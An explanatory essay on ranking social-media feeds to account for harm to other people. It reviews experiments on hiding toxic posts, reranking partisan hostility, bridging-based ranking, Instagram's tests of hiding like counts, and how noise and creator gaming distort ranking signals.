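Harm that spreads through viewers is easier to study because researchers can change what people see and then read what they write. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) did this without the platforms' help in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They recruited 742 people, mostly through adverts on Twitter, to install a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the first two weeks, the extension only recorded activity. For the next six, it hid toxic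 text from a randomly chosen group, who were not told when the hiding started.

The classifier predicted the share of human annotators who would call a piece of text toxic, and the extension hid anything that scored above 0.3. This removed 6.6% of what the platforms tried to show the treated users and cut the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%.

The treated users' own posts and comments became less toxic, by 30% of the average on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, with no clear change on YouTube. This is good evidence of a spillover, since other people read those posts and benefit whatever the reason for the change. The users may have had fewer occasions to be rude rather than become kinder, because someone who can't see an insult can't answer it with another.

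Hiding toxic posts also reduced engagement. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and the number of adverts people saw there fell by 27%. Time on YouTube fell by 7%, and the change on Twitter was too small to distinguish from zero. Users spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other social sites, mostly ones like Reddit, where the extension hid nothing, so they may have seen some toxic posts there instead.

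The drop in engagement doesn't show that users were worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although doing so earned them nothing. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts than neutral ones, which suggests that they disliked reading the hateful ones. The researchers found no such difference for posts that were merely profane. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026, and the new abstract doesn't mention welfare. They have also registered a test of whether delays caused by a browser extension affect users' experience (AEA RCT Registry, *Perception of browser extension*, 2026). They expect no effect but will adjust their results if they find one.

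Two much larger experiments found no sign that toxicity spreads. Grüning and Katsaros analysed the Nextdoor filter from 2022 and a stronger one the company tested from November 2023, with 100,000 users in each trial. The stronger filter used Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, to score posts and comments as soon as people wrote them, and hid those that scored above 0.70. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* reports a third comparison, from a platform where some users received randomly drawn posts instead of their personalized feed.

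| Experiment | Change in what people saw | Change in what they wrote or shared |
|---|---|---|
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Average toxicity down 73% | Own posts 30% less toxic on Facebook, 25% less on Twitter |
| Grüning and Katsaros, first trial | Views of offensive comments down 12% | No detectable change |
| Grüning and Katsaros, second trial | Views of offensive posts down 95% | No detectable change |
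| *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) | Toxic posts viewed down 49% among the most exposed users | Toxic posts shared down 34% among those most interested in them |

The second Nextdoor trial is weaker evidence against contagion than it looks, because users saw very little offensive content. In the control group, only about one viewed post in 1,700 was offensive by the filter's standard, whereas the browser extension hid about one item in 15. Nextdoor users also wrote so few offensive comments, about two per thousand people, that a fall of up to roughly a third could have gone undetected. The Nextdoor and browser extension results are compatible if toxicity spreads mainly where it is common.

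The Nextdoor trials also could not show how authors respond to losing readers. The company randomized viewers, so an offensive post lost about as much of its audience whichever group its author was in. After a full launch, Tom might get fewer laughs and find another subject. Grüning and Katsaros think authors also need to be told about the demotion. They cite a study of Facebook in which removing a comment and notifying its author made similar comments less likely, while silently filtering it had no significant effect.

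The fall in sharing in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* is harder to interpret because people can't share toxic posts they never see, and sharing fell by less than exposure did. Random selection also increased exposure among the users who had seen the least, from 10 toxic posts a month to 13. Demoting posts with a classifier could avoid that increase.

### Reranking partisan hostility

An experiment on X came closer to measuring harm to targets by asking viewers how they felt about the people many of the posts attacked. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. *Science* published the study in 2025.

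A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight traits, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of these traits. After three days without changes, the extension reranked some participants' feeds for a week. For one group, it moved hostile posts far down, which cut exposure to them by 91%. For another, it moved additional hostile posts up, which raised exposure by 23%. Each group had its own control group.

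Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The table gives the effects with 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
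| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

The two rerankings had effects in opposite directions, which makes the result more convincing, although the intervals are wide and two nearly reach zero. The effects on anger and sadness weren't detectable after the experiment. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that it is unknown whether the change in warmth persists. In the 2024 version of the paper, neither reranking had a significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts.

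These numbers give a rough estimate of the effect of showing one hostile post. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them (10.6%) hostile. Removing 91% of those for a week meant about 107 fewer hostile posts, so each removal added 0.02 points of warmth. In the other group, about 27 extra hostile posts lowered warmth by 2.48 points, or 0.09 each. The two estimates could differ by chance, or because the added posts were worse than usual. The extension took them from other participants' feeds and chose ones that matched the viewer's politics.

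A loss of warmth toward a group causes harm if it leads someone to treat people worse, which the experiment didn't measure. A Republican isn't directly worse off when a stranger in another state likes Republicans 0.02 points less. Still, the approach detects changes of opinion that don't show up in clicks.

### Favouring posts that both sides approve of

Instead of looking for harmful posts, a ranker can look for posts that divided groups both approve of. This is bridging-based ranking. A simple version multiplies the predicted approval rates of two groups:

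b(k) = a₁(k) × a₂(k)

Suppose a town is arguing over whether to merge two schools. The figures below are invented.

| Post | Approval among supporters | Approval among opponents | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack on the merger's opponents | 70% | 4% | 37% | 0.03 |
| A guide to the new bus routes | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.09 |
| Tom's post about Ruth | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.16 |

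The attack has higher average approval than the bus guide, but the bridging score ranks the bus guide higher. The opponents' low approval is an indirect estimate of the spillover on them. The ranker can predict their approval even if no opponent will ever see the post, so it doesn't need to wait for complaints.

But Tom's post comes first on both measures. Supporters and opponents of the merger can laugh at the head teacher together, and Ruth's own view hardly affects either group's average. Bridging protects the groups whose approval the ranker counts, but not an individual, or a small minority that both large groups dislike.

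Researchers have tested several rankers of this general kind in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition to design better feeds. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report results for 9,386 Americans who used a browser extension on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 election. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five rankers or to a control group. Three rankers came from the competition, and the organizers added the two based on Perspective. The experiment ran for six months, though some rankers started late.

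The polarization index combines people's feelings about the two parties with how comfortable they would be having a friend from the other party. Effects are in standard deviations.

| Ranker | What it did | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments with traits such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered those with insults, attacks on identity or moral outrage | −0.042 |
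| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of either party | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |

Pooling all five gave a reduction of 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings for their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues call this similar to the 2.1 points on X. But the X figure measures only warmth towards the other party, while part of the 1.5 points came from people feeling less warmly towards their own.

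Only Diverse Approval, of the five rankers, ranks by predicted approval across groups. Its effect wasn't significant, so the case for bridging in that strict sense is still weak. Adding a penalty for toxic traits to Uprank Bridging seemed to help, but the difference between the versions with and without the penalty wasn't significant either.

Across all five, time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, while time on X rose by 0.32. An index of users' experiences got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence, though general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

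Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranker for everybody, because creators would adapt to it and users who became less hostile would share less hostile posts. Their extension also didn't reach phones, where people do most of their scrolling. It is reasonable to expect larger effects, but the experiment couldn't test for them.

Another recent experiment ranked toxic posts and posts by "super-posters" lower, and made constructive dialogue more likely to appear. Northwestern University (2026) reports that this reduced exposure to toxic content and that people still enjoyed the platform. The study analysed about 20 million posts over two months.

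### Who decides what counts as harm

All of these rankers depend on a definition of a bad post. Perspective defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. That definition may cover friends swearing about football, but not a polite, false rumour that gets Ruth fired. The survey by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues shows how hard it is to define a bad post, since people found a profane post more entertaining than a similar clean one and a hateful post less entertaining.

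One reply is to penalize each trait separately, based on its measured effects. An exploratory analysis in the X experiment gives this some support. Three of the eight traits predicted colder feelings: hostility to the other party, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and biased treatment of political facts. But measuring an effect doesn't settle whether it is harmful. Opposing a bipartisan deal is an ordinary political position, and if a party has behaved badly, people who read about it may have good reason to like it less. Requiring a post to have four traits protects someone who merely opposes a deal, but not someone who is also angry about it.

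Demotion can also affect minorities most. Grüning and Katsaros note that Perspective has documented biases, and cite research on how annotators' identities affect what they call toxic. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts in standard English and 6% in a minority dialect, a ranker that demotes flagged posts will demote harmless posts in the dialect three times as often. Bridging can similarly give low scores to harmless posts that matter mainly to a minority. For example, a post about wheelchair ramps may matter enormously to the people who need them but bore everyone else.

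Supporters of demotion can answer that the posts it hides often target minorities, so leaving the feed alone also harms them. A company can check error rates for each group and adjust its thresholds. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers behind the X experiment, told Northeastern University that the team was careful not to remove anything because of concerns about censorship. A demoted post can still be found, but if nobody scrolls down to it, its author may see little difference from removal. Notifying authors and letting them appeal would make mistakes easier to correct.

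Some outrage helps victims. Suppose Ruth publishes the messages she has received since Tom's post and calls the senders cowards. Her post is angry and insulting, so a toxicity classifier may well flag it, but it may also bring her support and make the next parent hesitate before writing to her. The most successful reordering in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge counted moral outrage as a negative trait and would probably have ranked her post lower.

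Stray and colleagues reply that their aim is to make conflict constructive, without eliminating it or enforcing consensus. That aim is sensible, but a post's tone doesn't show who started the quarrel, so a ranker that scores posts by tone can't take this into account. It would be better to count the benefits as well as the harm. If Ruth's post harms the senders by 2 units and benefits her and others they might have targeted by 5, its effect on other people is +3, and the ranker should raise it. A classifier trained to recognize insults would estimate only the harm to the senders.

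## Hiding like counts on Instagram

Demoting a post reduces how many people see it, but those who do see it can still see how many likes it has. In 2019 Instagram, owned by Facebook (now Meta), began testing a feed in which only a post's author could see that number, a change the company called Project Daisy. Leaked documents show the change's benefits for users, its downsides, and why Instagram launched a much weaker version.

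### What a public count does to other people

Joe's photo of a loaf has 12 likes. Cara, whose last photo got four, may feel worse when she sees the count, and everyone who sees the photo can judge Joe by it. The count can also help people, since Omar can take a high one as a sign that a post may be worth his time.

*Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a draft paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center and Public Interest Tech Lab, summarizes the company's research on the effects of like counts. In a survey of 36,000 teenagers in the US, the UK and India, 27% of the girls said that seeing other people's like counts often or very often made them think less of themselves. Fear of being judged also seems to stop people posting. When Instagram asked people why they had abandoned a post, 32% of all respondents and 37% of teenagers said one reason was that it wouldn't get enough likes or comments.

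A ranker can do little about any of this. It could show Cara fewer posts with high like counts, but she would miss those posts, including some from friends. It can do even less for Joe. If it shows his photo to fewer people, he will get fewer likes, and the count will look worse to those who see it. If it shows the photo to more people, the count will rise and Cara will have more to compare herself with. The harm comes from the like count the app displays beside the post, so the direct remedy is to change the display.

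### The tests

Instagram first hid like counts in Canada in May 2019, then in Ireland, Italy, Japan, Brazil, Australia and New Zealand, according to Fortune (2019). A US test followed in November. Users could still see the counts on their own posts. The company also considered milder versions. A news article archived by News Sniffer describes one that would have kept a rounded figure such as "thousands of likes".

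The main experiment ran from 14 November to 25 December 2019 and gave the new version to 12% of Instagram's monthly users worldwide. It was a network test, which gives connected groups of people the same version. If Instagram had picked users individually, a user with the new version would have stopped seeing other people's counts, but about 88% of that user's followers would still have seen theirs. The test would have measured the relief of not comparing oneself with others, but almost none of the relief of not being judged.

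Even when a test assigns connected groups of people to the new version, some of an author's audience still has the old one. If Instagram's groups contained 40% of people's interactions, as the clusters in Facebook's stories experiment did, and 12% of everybody else also had the new version, then only about 47% of Joe's audience would have been unable to see his like count. A full launch could therefore have helped authors more than the test suggested.

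Instagram also surveyed users before the test, in its third week, and in early January. The two later surveys each had about 2,700 younger users and 2,900 older ones per version. The Harvard paper describes the survey as part of the network test in its results tables, but as a standard A/B test in its list of studies. If it was a standard A/B test, the answers mostly reflect what people felt as viewers.

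### Less comparison, but no visible gain in well-being

The table gives younger users' average answers in January, on what appears to be a five-point scale.

| Question | Counts visible | Counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How much did you care about the number of likes you got? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
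| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Would hiding counts make Instagram better or worse for you? | 3.12 | 3.30 |

People compared likes less often, but they felt no better when looking at their feeds.

A broader measure, negative social comparison, tracks whether other people's posts make users feel worse about themselves. It fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale (±0.08), and by 0.24 among teenage girls (±0.23), according to a New York University team's compilation of Meta's internal research. Both intervals come close to zero, especially the one for girls. The Harvard paper lists a 2% reduction, which is presumably the same result, since 0.10 is 2% of five points.

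Two of the compilers, Haidt and Rausch (2026), take a clear position in the wider debate, arguing in *Social media is harming adolescents* that the damage is large enough to show up across whole populations. The compilation also relies on documents from leaks and lawsuits, and a whistleblower or a plaintiff's lawyer has more reason to publish a study that found harm than one that didn't. That is a reason to doubt that the collection is representative, but it is not a reason to doubt that the company measured these particular effects. The company has objected to how others read its research. Raychoudhury (2021), then its head of research, wrote in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that its slides were meant for people who understood the limitations of the work.

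In 2020, staff presented the results to Mark Zuckerberg. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) quotes their slide: "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures."

This is compatible with a real fall in comparison. If each one-point fall in comparison raised well-being by 0.3 points, a fall of 0.10 would raise it by 0.03. With about 2,700 people per version and a standard deviation of 1, the survey's margin of error is about 0.05, so it would probably not detect a gain that small. The change may also have had drawbacks that offset the gain. Popular posts became harder to spot, and people gave 1.2% fewer likes and 2.1% fewer comments, so authors received less of the feedback many of them post for.

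The claim in the Harvard paper's summary that Daisy had positive effects on teenagers' well-being is too strong. The positive answers came from asking people whether hiding counts would make Instagram better for them, which measures their opinion of the feature. Answers about how they felt didn't change.

Another weakness of the survey figures is that people chose whether to respond. If people who enjoy surveys are also less bothered by likes, the average effect among respondents will differ from the effect on everyone. The problem is more serious if hiding counts changes who responds. Replacing one respondent in twenty with somebody who scores two points lower would move a group's average by 0.10, the whole estimated effect. Replacing about one in eight would account for the girls' result. The two groups had similar numbers of respondents (2,711 and 2,794 younger users in January), which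 is mildly reassuring, but the mix of people could still differ.

The usage and revenue figures don't have this problem because the company records them for everyone in the test. Instagram's revenue fell by 1.0% (±0.9%), clicks on adverts by 0.9% and time on the app by 0.3%. The number of people posting didn't detectably change (−0.01%, ±0.33%). If hiding counts made people less afraid to post, either the effect was small or the loss of feedback cancelled it out.

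Facebook tested hiding like counts on its main app in Australia. Teenagers and adults worried less about being judged, but older users had never worried much about likes. Facebook's measure of meaningful social interactions, which the company used to judge whether its feed was healthier, fell during the test, with points for reactions down by 1.65% and points for comments down by 0.79%.

### Evidence from outside the company

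Since 2012, the artist Ben Grosser has made browser extensions that hide the numbers on social media. In *Why Instagram's Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt*, he writes that his own research strongly contradicts Instagram's conclusion and that visible numbers have profound effects. He bases this on a peer-reviewed article from 2014 and years of listening to people who used his tools.

Those people chose to install an extension that hides numbers, so the numbers probably bothered them more than they bother most users. His Facebook tool also removed every number, a bigger change than removing likes. But an extension can't hide Joe's count from his followers, so these reports leave out any relief from being judged. Grosser and Instagram could both be right if hiding numbers helps some people a great deal and does little for the average user. Adam Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, similarly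 told reporters that the change had affected people's feelings less than the company expected but had been "pretty polarizing", according to Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*.

People also disagree over whether like counts help users find good posts. Karen North, a specialist in social media and psychology at the University of Southern California, told Fortune that people use likes to understand what is popular, and that hiding them takes away "the coming together of groups". Nieman Lab's *A thumb on the scale*, by contrast, cites research suggesting that hiding likes could make Facebook fairer and reduce misinformation.

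Whether hiding like counts is a good idea depends on how well a count indicates quality. One participant in Instagram's research said he would scroll past a meme but might read it if it had a hundred thousand likes. That number is useful to him if the likes came from people who read the meme and enjoyed it. But if they came from people who, like him, stopped only because others had, a few lucky early likes could have produced most of the total. Hiding the count still preserves some of its information, since the ranker can use likes to decide what to show.

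### From a default to an option

Instagram's research team tentatively recommended a launch but admitted that, on the evidence, it was "a judgment call". Hiding like counts slightly reduced both social comparison and revenue, and there was no agreed way to weigh one against the other. The team seems to have decided in favor of a launch because of the "overwhelmingly positive" response from policy makers, the press and academics. It advised against a launch on Facebook, where likes were not a top concern.

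Instagram was due to start hiding like counts on 3 March 2020, but the launch didn't happen. A later internal document discussed whether to launch with more research and some adjustments or to block the change because it had missed commercial targets, including revenue. Dazed instead attributes the delay to the company pausing its experiments because of COVID-19. The published documents don't show how much each reason mattered.

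Abril (2021), in *Are you 'frenvious' on Instagram?*, reported that by April 2021 the company was instead testing an option to hide like counts. It launched the option in May. Counts stayed visible unless a user turned them off, either on everyone else's posts or on their own. Facebook (2021) said that hiding counts had benefited some people but annoyed others, who used likes to see what was popular. The announcement didn't mention revenue.

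Wells and colleagues found a further motive in the documents. Senior executives had argued to Zuckerberg that a launch would make the company look good, because the press and parents would take it as a sign that Instagram cared about its users. An October 2023 court complaint against Meta, reposted in *Facebook and Instagram's Utilization of Dopamine-Driven Features to Foster User Engagement* (metaeatsbrains, 2023), alleges that Meta misrepresented why it hadn't made hidden counts the default for young users. Mosseri's public account, that the change did little for how people felt, agrees with the slide that staff showed Zuckerberg, though.

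### What a personal setting can fix

The case for letting users choose whether to see like counts is stronger than the company's motives might suggest, because people differ so much. In an internal study from June 2019 obtained by The Wire, seeing more likes on friends' posts was associated with more social comparison in India and the US. Yet most of the people interviewed in India firmly opposed removing the counts.

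Suppose a post with 100,000 likes reaches 1,000 people. Seeing the count makes 200 of them feel worse by 0.05 units each. The count helps the other 800 decide what to read, which is worth 0.01 units to each. The table compares five policies.

| Policy | Gain to the 800 | Loss to the 200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the count to everyone | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| Hide it from everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Show it by default, and all 200 turn it off | 8 | 0 | 8 |
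| Show it by default, and 20 of the 200 turn it off | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Hide it by default, and 80 of the 800 turn it on | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Letting people choose whether to hide like counts is by far the best policy if everyone uses the setting. But most people stick with the defaults, as Platformer points out, and if only one in ten changes the setting, hiding counts by default does better than showing them. Instagram's own research found teenagers who wanted to spend less time on the app but couldn't, and they may not be the most likely to look through its settings.

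The people who suffer in this example can protect themselves, but Joe can't fully do so, because whether Nina sees his 12 likes depends partly on her setting. She has no reason to change it for his sake, so if she finds counts useful, she will leave them on.

Joe can hide the count on his own posts, but this works less well if only a few people do it. Popular users have good reason to show their counts, so people may assume a hidden count is low. Users with middling counts would then have a reason to show theirs too, so that nobody assumes they are lower, and hiding would look even worse. If Instagram hid everyone's counts, Nina couldn't infer anything about Joe from a missing one.

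The same setting could protect Cara from comparing herself with others, if the people she compares herself with used it. They don't feel her discomfort, so too few of them will. Instagram's research suggests that these people are the owners of top accounts. It found that top accounts, not friends, drove comparisons of appearance, and that teenage girls saw five times as many posts from top accounts as from friends. These owners probably have the most to lose by hiding their likes. Bloomberg's *Instagram will let users hide likes. Follower counts are staying* adds that everyone's follower numbers remained public, so people could still measure their popularity. One student told Wells and colleagues that her classmates talked about follower counts as if the numbers were stamped on people's foreheads.

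A rounded or capped count might work better than showing exact counts or hiding them all. The June 2019 study suggested capping the number of reactions shown on other people's posts where users valued the counts more than the counts hurt them. If Instagram showed a figure only above 1,000 likes, Joe's 12 and Cara's 4 would look the same to everybody, and Omar could still tell that a video was popular. Cara would still see that stars got far more likes than she did, but she wouldn't see that Joe got eight more.

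## Gaming and misestimating spillovers

Instagram could hide like counts without judging individual posts, but a ranker with a spillover term has to estimate every post's effect on other users and rank posts using those estimates. Some estimates will be wrong by chance or because someone who benefits from the error has manipulated them.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. A Goodhart effect occurs when a measure stops tracking what it stood for once a system optimizes it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four causes in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, building on an earlier classification by Garrabrant. Sorting by the measure can select noise, a pattern can fail at extreme values, an intervention can break the link between the measure and the goal, and people with other aims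 can exploit the measure.

### Sorting selects noise

Suppose a thousand candidate posts each do other people exactly 1 unit of good per showing. The ranker's estimates of this good are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 2. The ten highest estimates will average about 6.3, of which 5.3 is error, because those posts do no more good than the rest.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards the average, and moves the noisier ones further:

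shrunk estimate = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m)

Here m is the average effect, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. If every post has the same true effect, τ is 0, every estimate shrinks to m, and the term no longer affects the order. If m is 1, τ is 1 and σ is 2, an estimate of 6 shrinks to 2.

Shrinkage can also change which post comes first. Say Tom's post has an estimate of 6 from a handful of reactions, with σ = 2, and Joe's has an estimate of 3 from several hundred, with σ = 0.5. With m and τ both 1, the shrunk estimates are 2.0 for Tom and 2.6 for Joe.

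The next table shows how much noise in estimates of effects on others can reduce the gains from ranking. It assumes that value to the viewer and true effects on others are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1. It also assumes that the ranker's estimates of value to the viewer are exact, while the errors in its estimates of effects on others have a standard deviation of 2. Gains are for the top 1% of posts, compared with an average candidate.

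| Ranking score | Gain to the viewer | Gain to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer value only | 2.67 | 0 | 2.67 |
| Viewer value plus raw estimate | 1.09 | 1.09 | 2.18 |
| Viewer value plus shrunk estimate | 2.43 | 0.49 | 2.92 |

Adding the raw spillover estimate is worse than ignoring other users, while adding the shrunk estimate is better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this problem the easiest Goodhart effect to beat, since one can "just use Bayes". Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable, since an inexact measure always diverges from the goal at the top of the range. Both are right, because shrinkage keeps the ranker from relying too much on the estimate but doesn't recover the information the estimate lacks.

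Shrinkage also works less well when a few errors are enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how likely extreme errors are. With long-tailed errors, pushing the measure ever higher can become useless for the goal or even harm it. Suppose a glitch adds 50 units to one estimate in a thousand. A set of a thousand candidates then has a 63% chance of containing at least one affected post. After shrinking by the factor of 0.2 used above, that post still has 10 unearned units, enough to outrank almost any other.

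### Patterns that fail at extreme values

A company studies threads with up to 20 comments and finds that more comments go with more benefit to other people. In this invented example, the true relationship for n comments is

effect on others = 0.5n − 0.005n²

A straight line through the origin fits the data well, with a slope of about 0.42 per comment. It predicts a benefit of 8.5 for a post that brings 20 comments, close to the true value of 8. But the ranker then searches for the posts that will bring the most comments, and finds one that will bring 200. The line predicts a benefit of 85 for that post, while the true effect is a loss of 100.

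The squared term was too small to notice in the threads the company studied. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a change of regime, in which a different process takes over beyond some point. For example, Cara's first 20 comments might come from people who know her and the next 180 from strangers who came to watch an argument. *Embedded Agency* compares the problem to extrapolation, and warns that it is harder to anticipate than noise because behaviour changes sharply. Shrinking estimates towards the average helps here only by accident. The company needs data from large threads or a limit on how far it relies on the line.

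### Signals that don't cause welfare

Suppose close friends exchange ten comments a month and each get 20 units of benefit from the friendship, while strangers exchange none and get nothing. A model trained on these records estimates that each comment adds 2 units. The company changes the ranker so that strangers also exchange ten comments a month, and predicts a gain of 20 units for each of them. They gain nothing, because the comments were a result of friendship and don't produce it.

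*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes this as a case where the measure and the goal have no causal link, so changing one may not change the other. More data of the same kind won't reveal the mistake, but a peer encouragement experiment could if it measured how the recipients feel.

An intervention can also change a causal relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind. Similarly, a kind comment may please Joe because somebody took the trouble to write it, and he may care less if the app prompts everyone to leave one.

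### Creators who know what counts

Tom wants his posts to rank higher. He can make them better for other people, or he can make them look better. Let q be the increase in the true effect and g the increase in the measured effect that is fake. If q costs him aq²/2, g costs him bg²/2, and each unit of measured effect earns him w, he does best with

q = w/a and g = w/b

Suppose real improvement is four times as hard as faking it, with a = 4 and b = 1, and w is 2. Tom adds 0.5 units of real benefit and 2 units of fake benefit. If each fake unit does 0.5 units of harm, say by wasting people's time, other people end up worse off by 0.5. Doubling the weight on the term doubles that loss. If the signal is made harder to fake, so that b rises to 4, Tom fakes only 0.5 units and other people gain 0.25.

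Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, study how to weight several signals when producers can manipulate them. In their model, two producers compete for the top place in one user's feed. The ranker predicts several behaviours, such as clicks and likes, and each prediction combines the post's value, a bias, random error and whatever effort the producer has put into faking that behaviour. A signal's value-faithfulness is how much higher its expected value is for the better post than for the worse one, before any faking. The best weights for the user are proportional to

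value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction error

The same rule could apply to signals of how a post affects others. If a survey answer has a faithfulness of 0.9 and a variance of 0.9, while a comment count has a faithfulness of 0.3 and a variance of 0.1, the comment count should get three times the weight, because the survey's extra noise outweighs its greater faithfulness.

The formula doesn't include how easily producers can fake a signal, because both producers face the same costs and so fake equally. Their efforts cancel out, and the better post is as likely to come first as it would be without faking. The ease of faking matters only to the producers, who waste effort keeping up with each other.

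Milli and colleagues note that this result wouldn't hold if the effort improved the posts. It also wouldn't hold if Tom could fake a signal more easily than Joe. And the model leaves out anyone the faking itself harms. If both producers mock Ruth to get more comments, their efforts cancel out in the ranking, but the mockery still hurts her.

Milli and colleagues tested their weights on data covering about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They set the value of a "love" reaction at 1 and valued other reactions by their correlation with it. For 2017, they used each month's weights to rank the next month's links. Their weights yielded more value than weights based on faithfulness alone or Facebook's own weights at the time. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better-quality sites, though neither was part of the objective. These results are encouraging about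 noise, but they don't test the theory about manipulation, because nobody in 2017 was responding to the new weights.

### Competition can help or hurt

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let creators choose both a level of quality and a level of gaming, meaning tricks that raise engagement but annoy users. Users ignore any post that leaves them worse off than doing something else. In the paper's simplest example, a user's welfare from a post is

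quality − gaming / t + α

where t is the user's tolerance for tricks and α is what a post with no effort behind it is worth. With t and α both 1, a post with 3 units of gaming needs at least 2 units of quality, or nobody will read it. Quality makes the tricks bearable, so the two go together, and Immorlica and colleagues prove that posts with more gaming have at least as much quality when users are alike and gaming costs something.

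So making tricks harder to use can lower the average quality of what people read, because creators who use fewer tricks have less to compensate for. But lower quality needn't make users worse off. The post with 3 units of gaming and 2 of quality leaves its reader with a welfare of 0, while a post with neither leaves the reader with 1. The same arithmetic helps explain the paper's finding that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than picking at random from the posts they would be willing to read, since random picks give creators no reason to use tricks.

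One test of the link between gaming and quality used a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who rated how angry each post's author seemed. Angrier posts had more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in users' personalized feeds and 0.09 in their chronological feeds. Both correlations are weak, and likes are a poor measure of quality for this purpose. The data would look the same if anger simply attracted likes.

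How creators get paid also affects how much value users get. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) models creators who each choose what to make and a service that shows each user the K most relevant posts. If creators earn in proportion to the value users get, users lose less than half of the highest achievable total value to competition. This guarantee improves as the service shows more posts and as users' choices become less predictable. If creators earn by exposure instead, the loss can come arbitrarily close to the whole total.

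For example, suppose 100 people would each get 0.1 units of value from any passable post, and 90 others would each get 1 unit from a good post about beekeeping. A beekeeper paid by the view would write the passable post because it reaches more people, even though its total value is 10 and the beekeeping post's is 90. She would write the beekeeping post if she were paid by value.

Paying creators for relevant posts can still leave some users with nothing they like. *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) considers rewards that favour more relevant posts and whose total never falls when a post becomes more relevant. Most common payment schemes fit this description. In a group of four creators and eight users, five users might like gossip, one bread, one bees and one gardening. If all four creators post gossip and share the audience equally, each gets 1.25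 readers. Switching to another topic would bring only 1, so nobody switches and three users get nothing. For large groups arranged like this, welfare is at most about K/(K + 1) of the best possible, where K is the number of posts each user sees, so it is about half when each user sees one post.

Yao and colleagues' solution is to make a creator's reward depend on the posts ranked below the creator's own. In the simplest version, where each user sees one post, the creator of the top post earns the difference between its relevance and the runner-up's. Two equally good gossip posts then earn nothing, so one of the creators switches to bread. The reward equals what the creator adds to the user's feed, so it resembles a Pigouvian adjustment. They prove that, with suitable settings, at least one stable outcome achieves the highest possible welfare, though creators might settle on a worse one.

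Both papers assume that the service measures relevance perfectly. If Tom can fake relevance, he gets paid for what he appears to add. The welfare totals also omit harm to targets such as Ruth.

### Five ways to cheat

| Tactic | What it exploits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement bait, such as "comment YES if you love your mum" | Credit for other people's comments | Documented; Facebook was already demoting it in 2018 |
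| Groups that agree to comment on one another's posts | The same | Predicted |
| Pretending to be about to quit | Extra weight for fragile creators | Predicted |
| Mass reporting of a harmless post | Penalties based on reports | Predicted |
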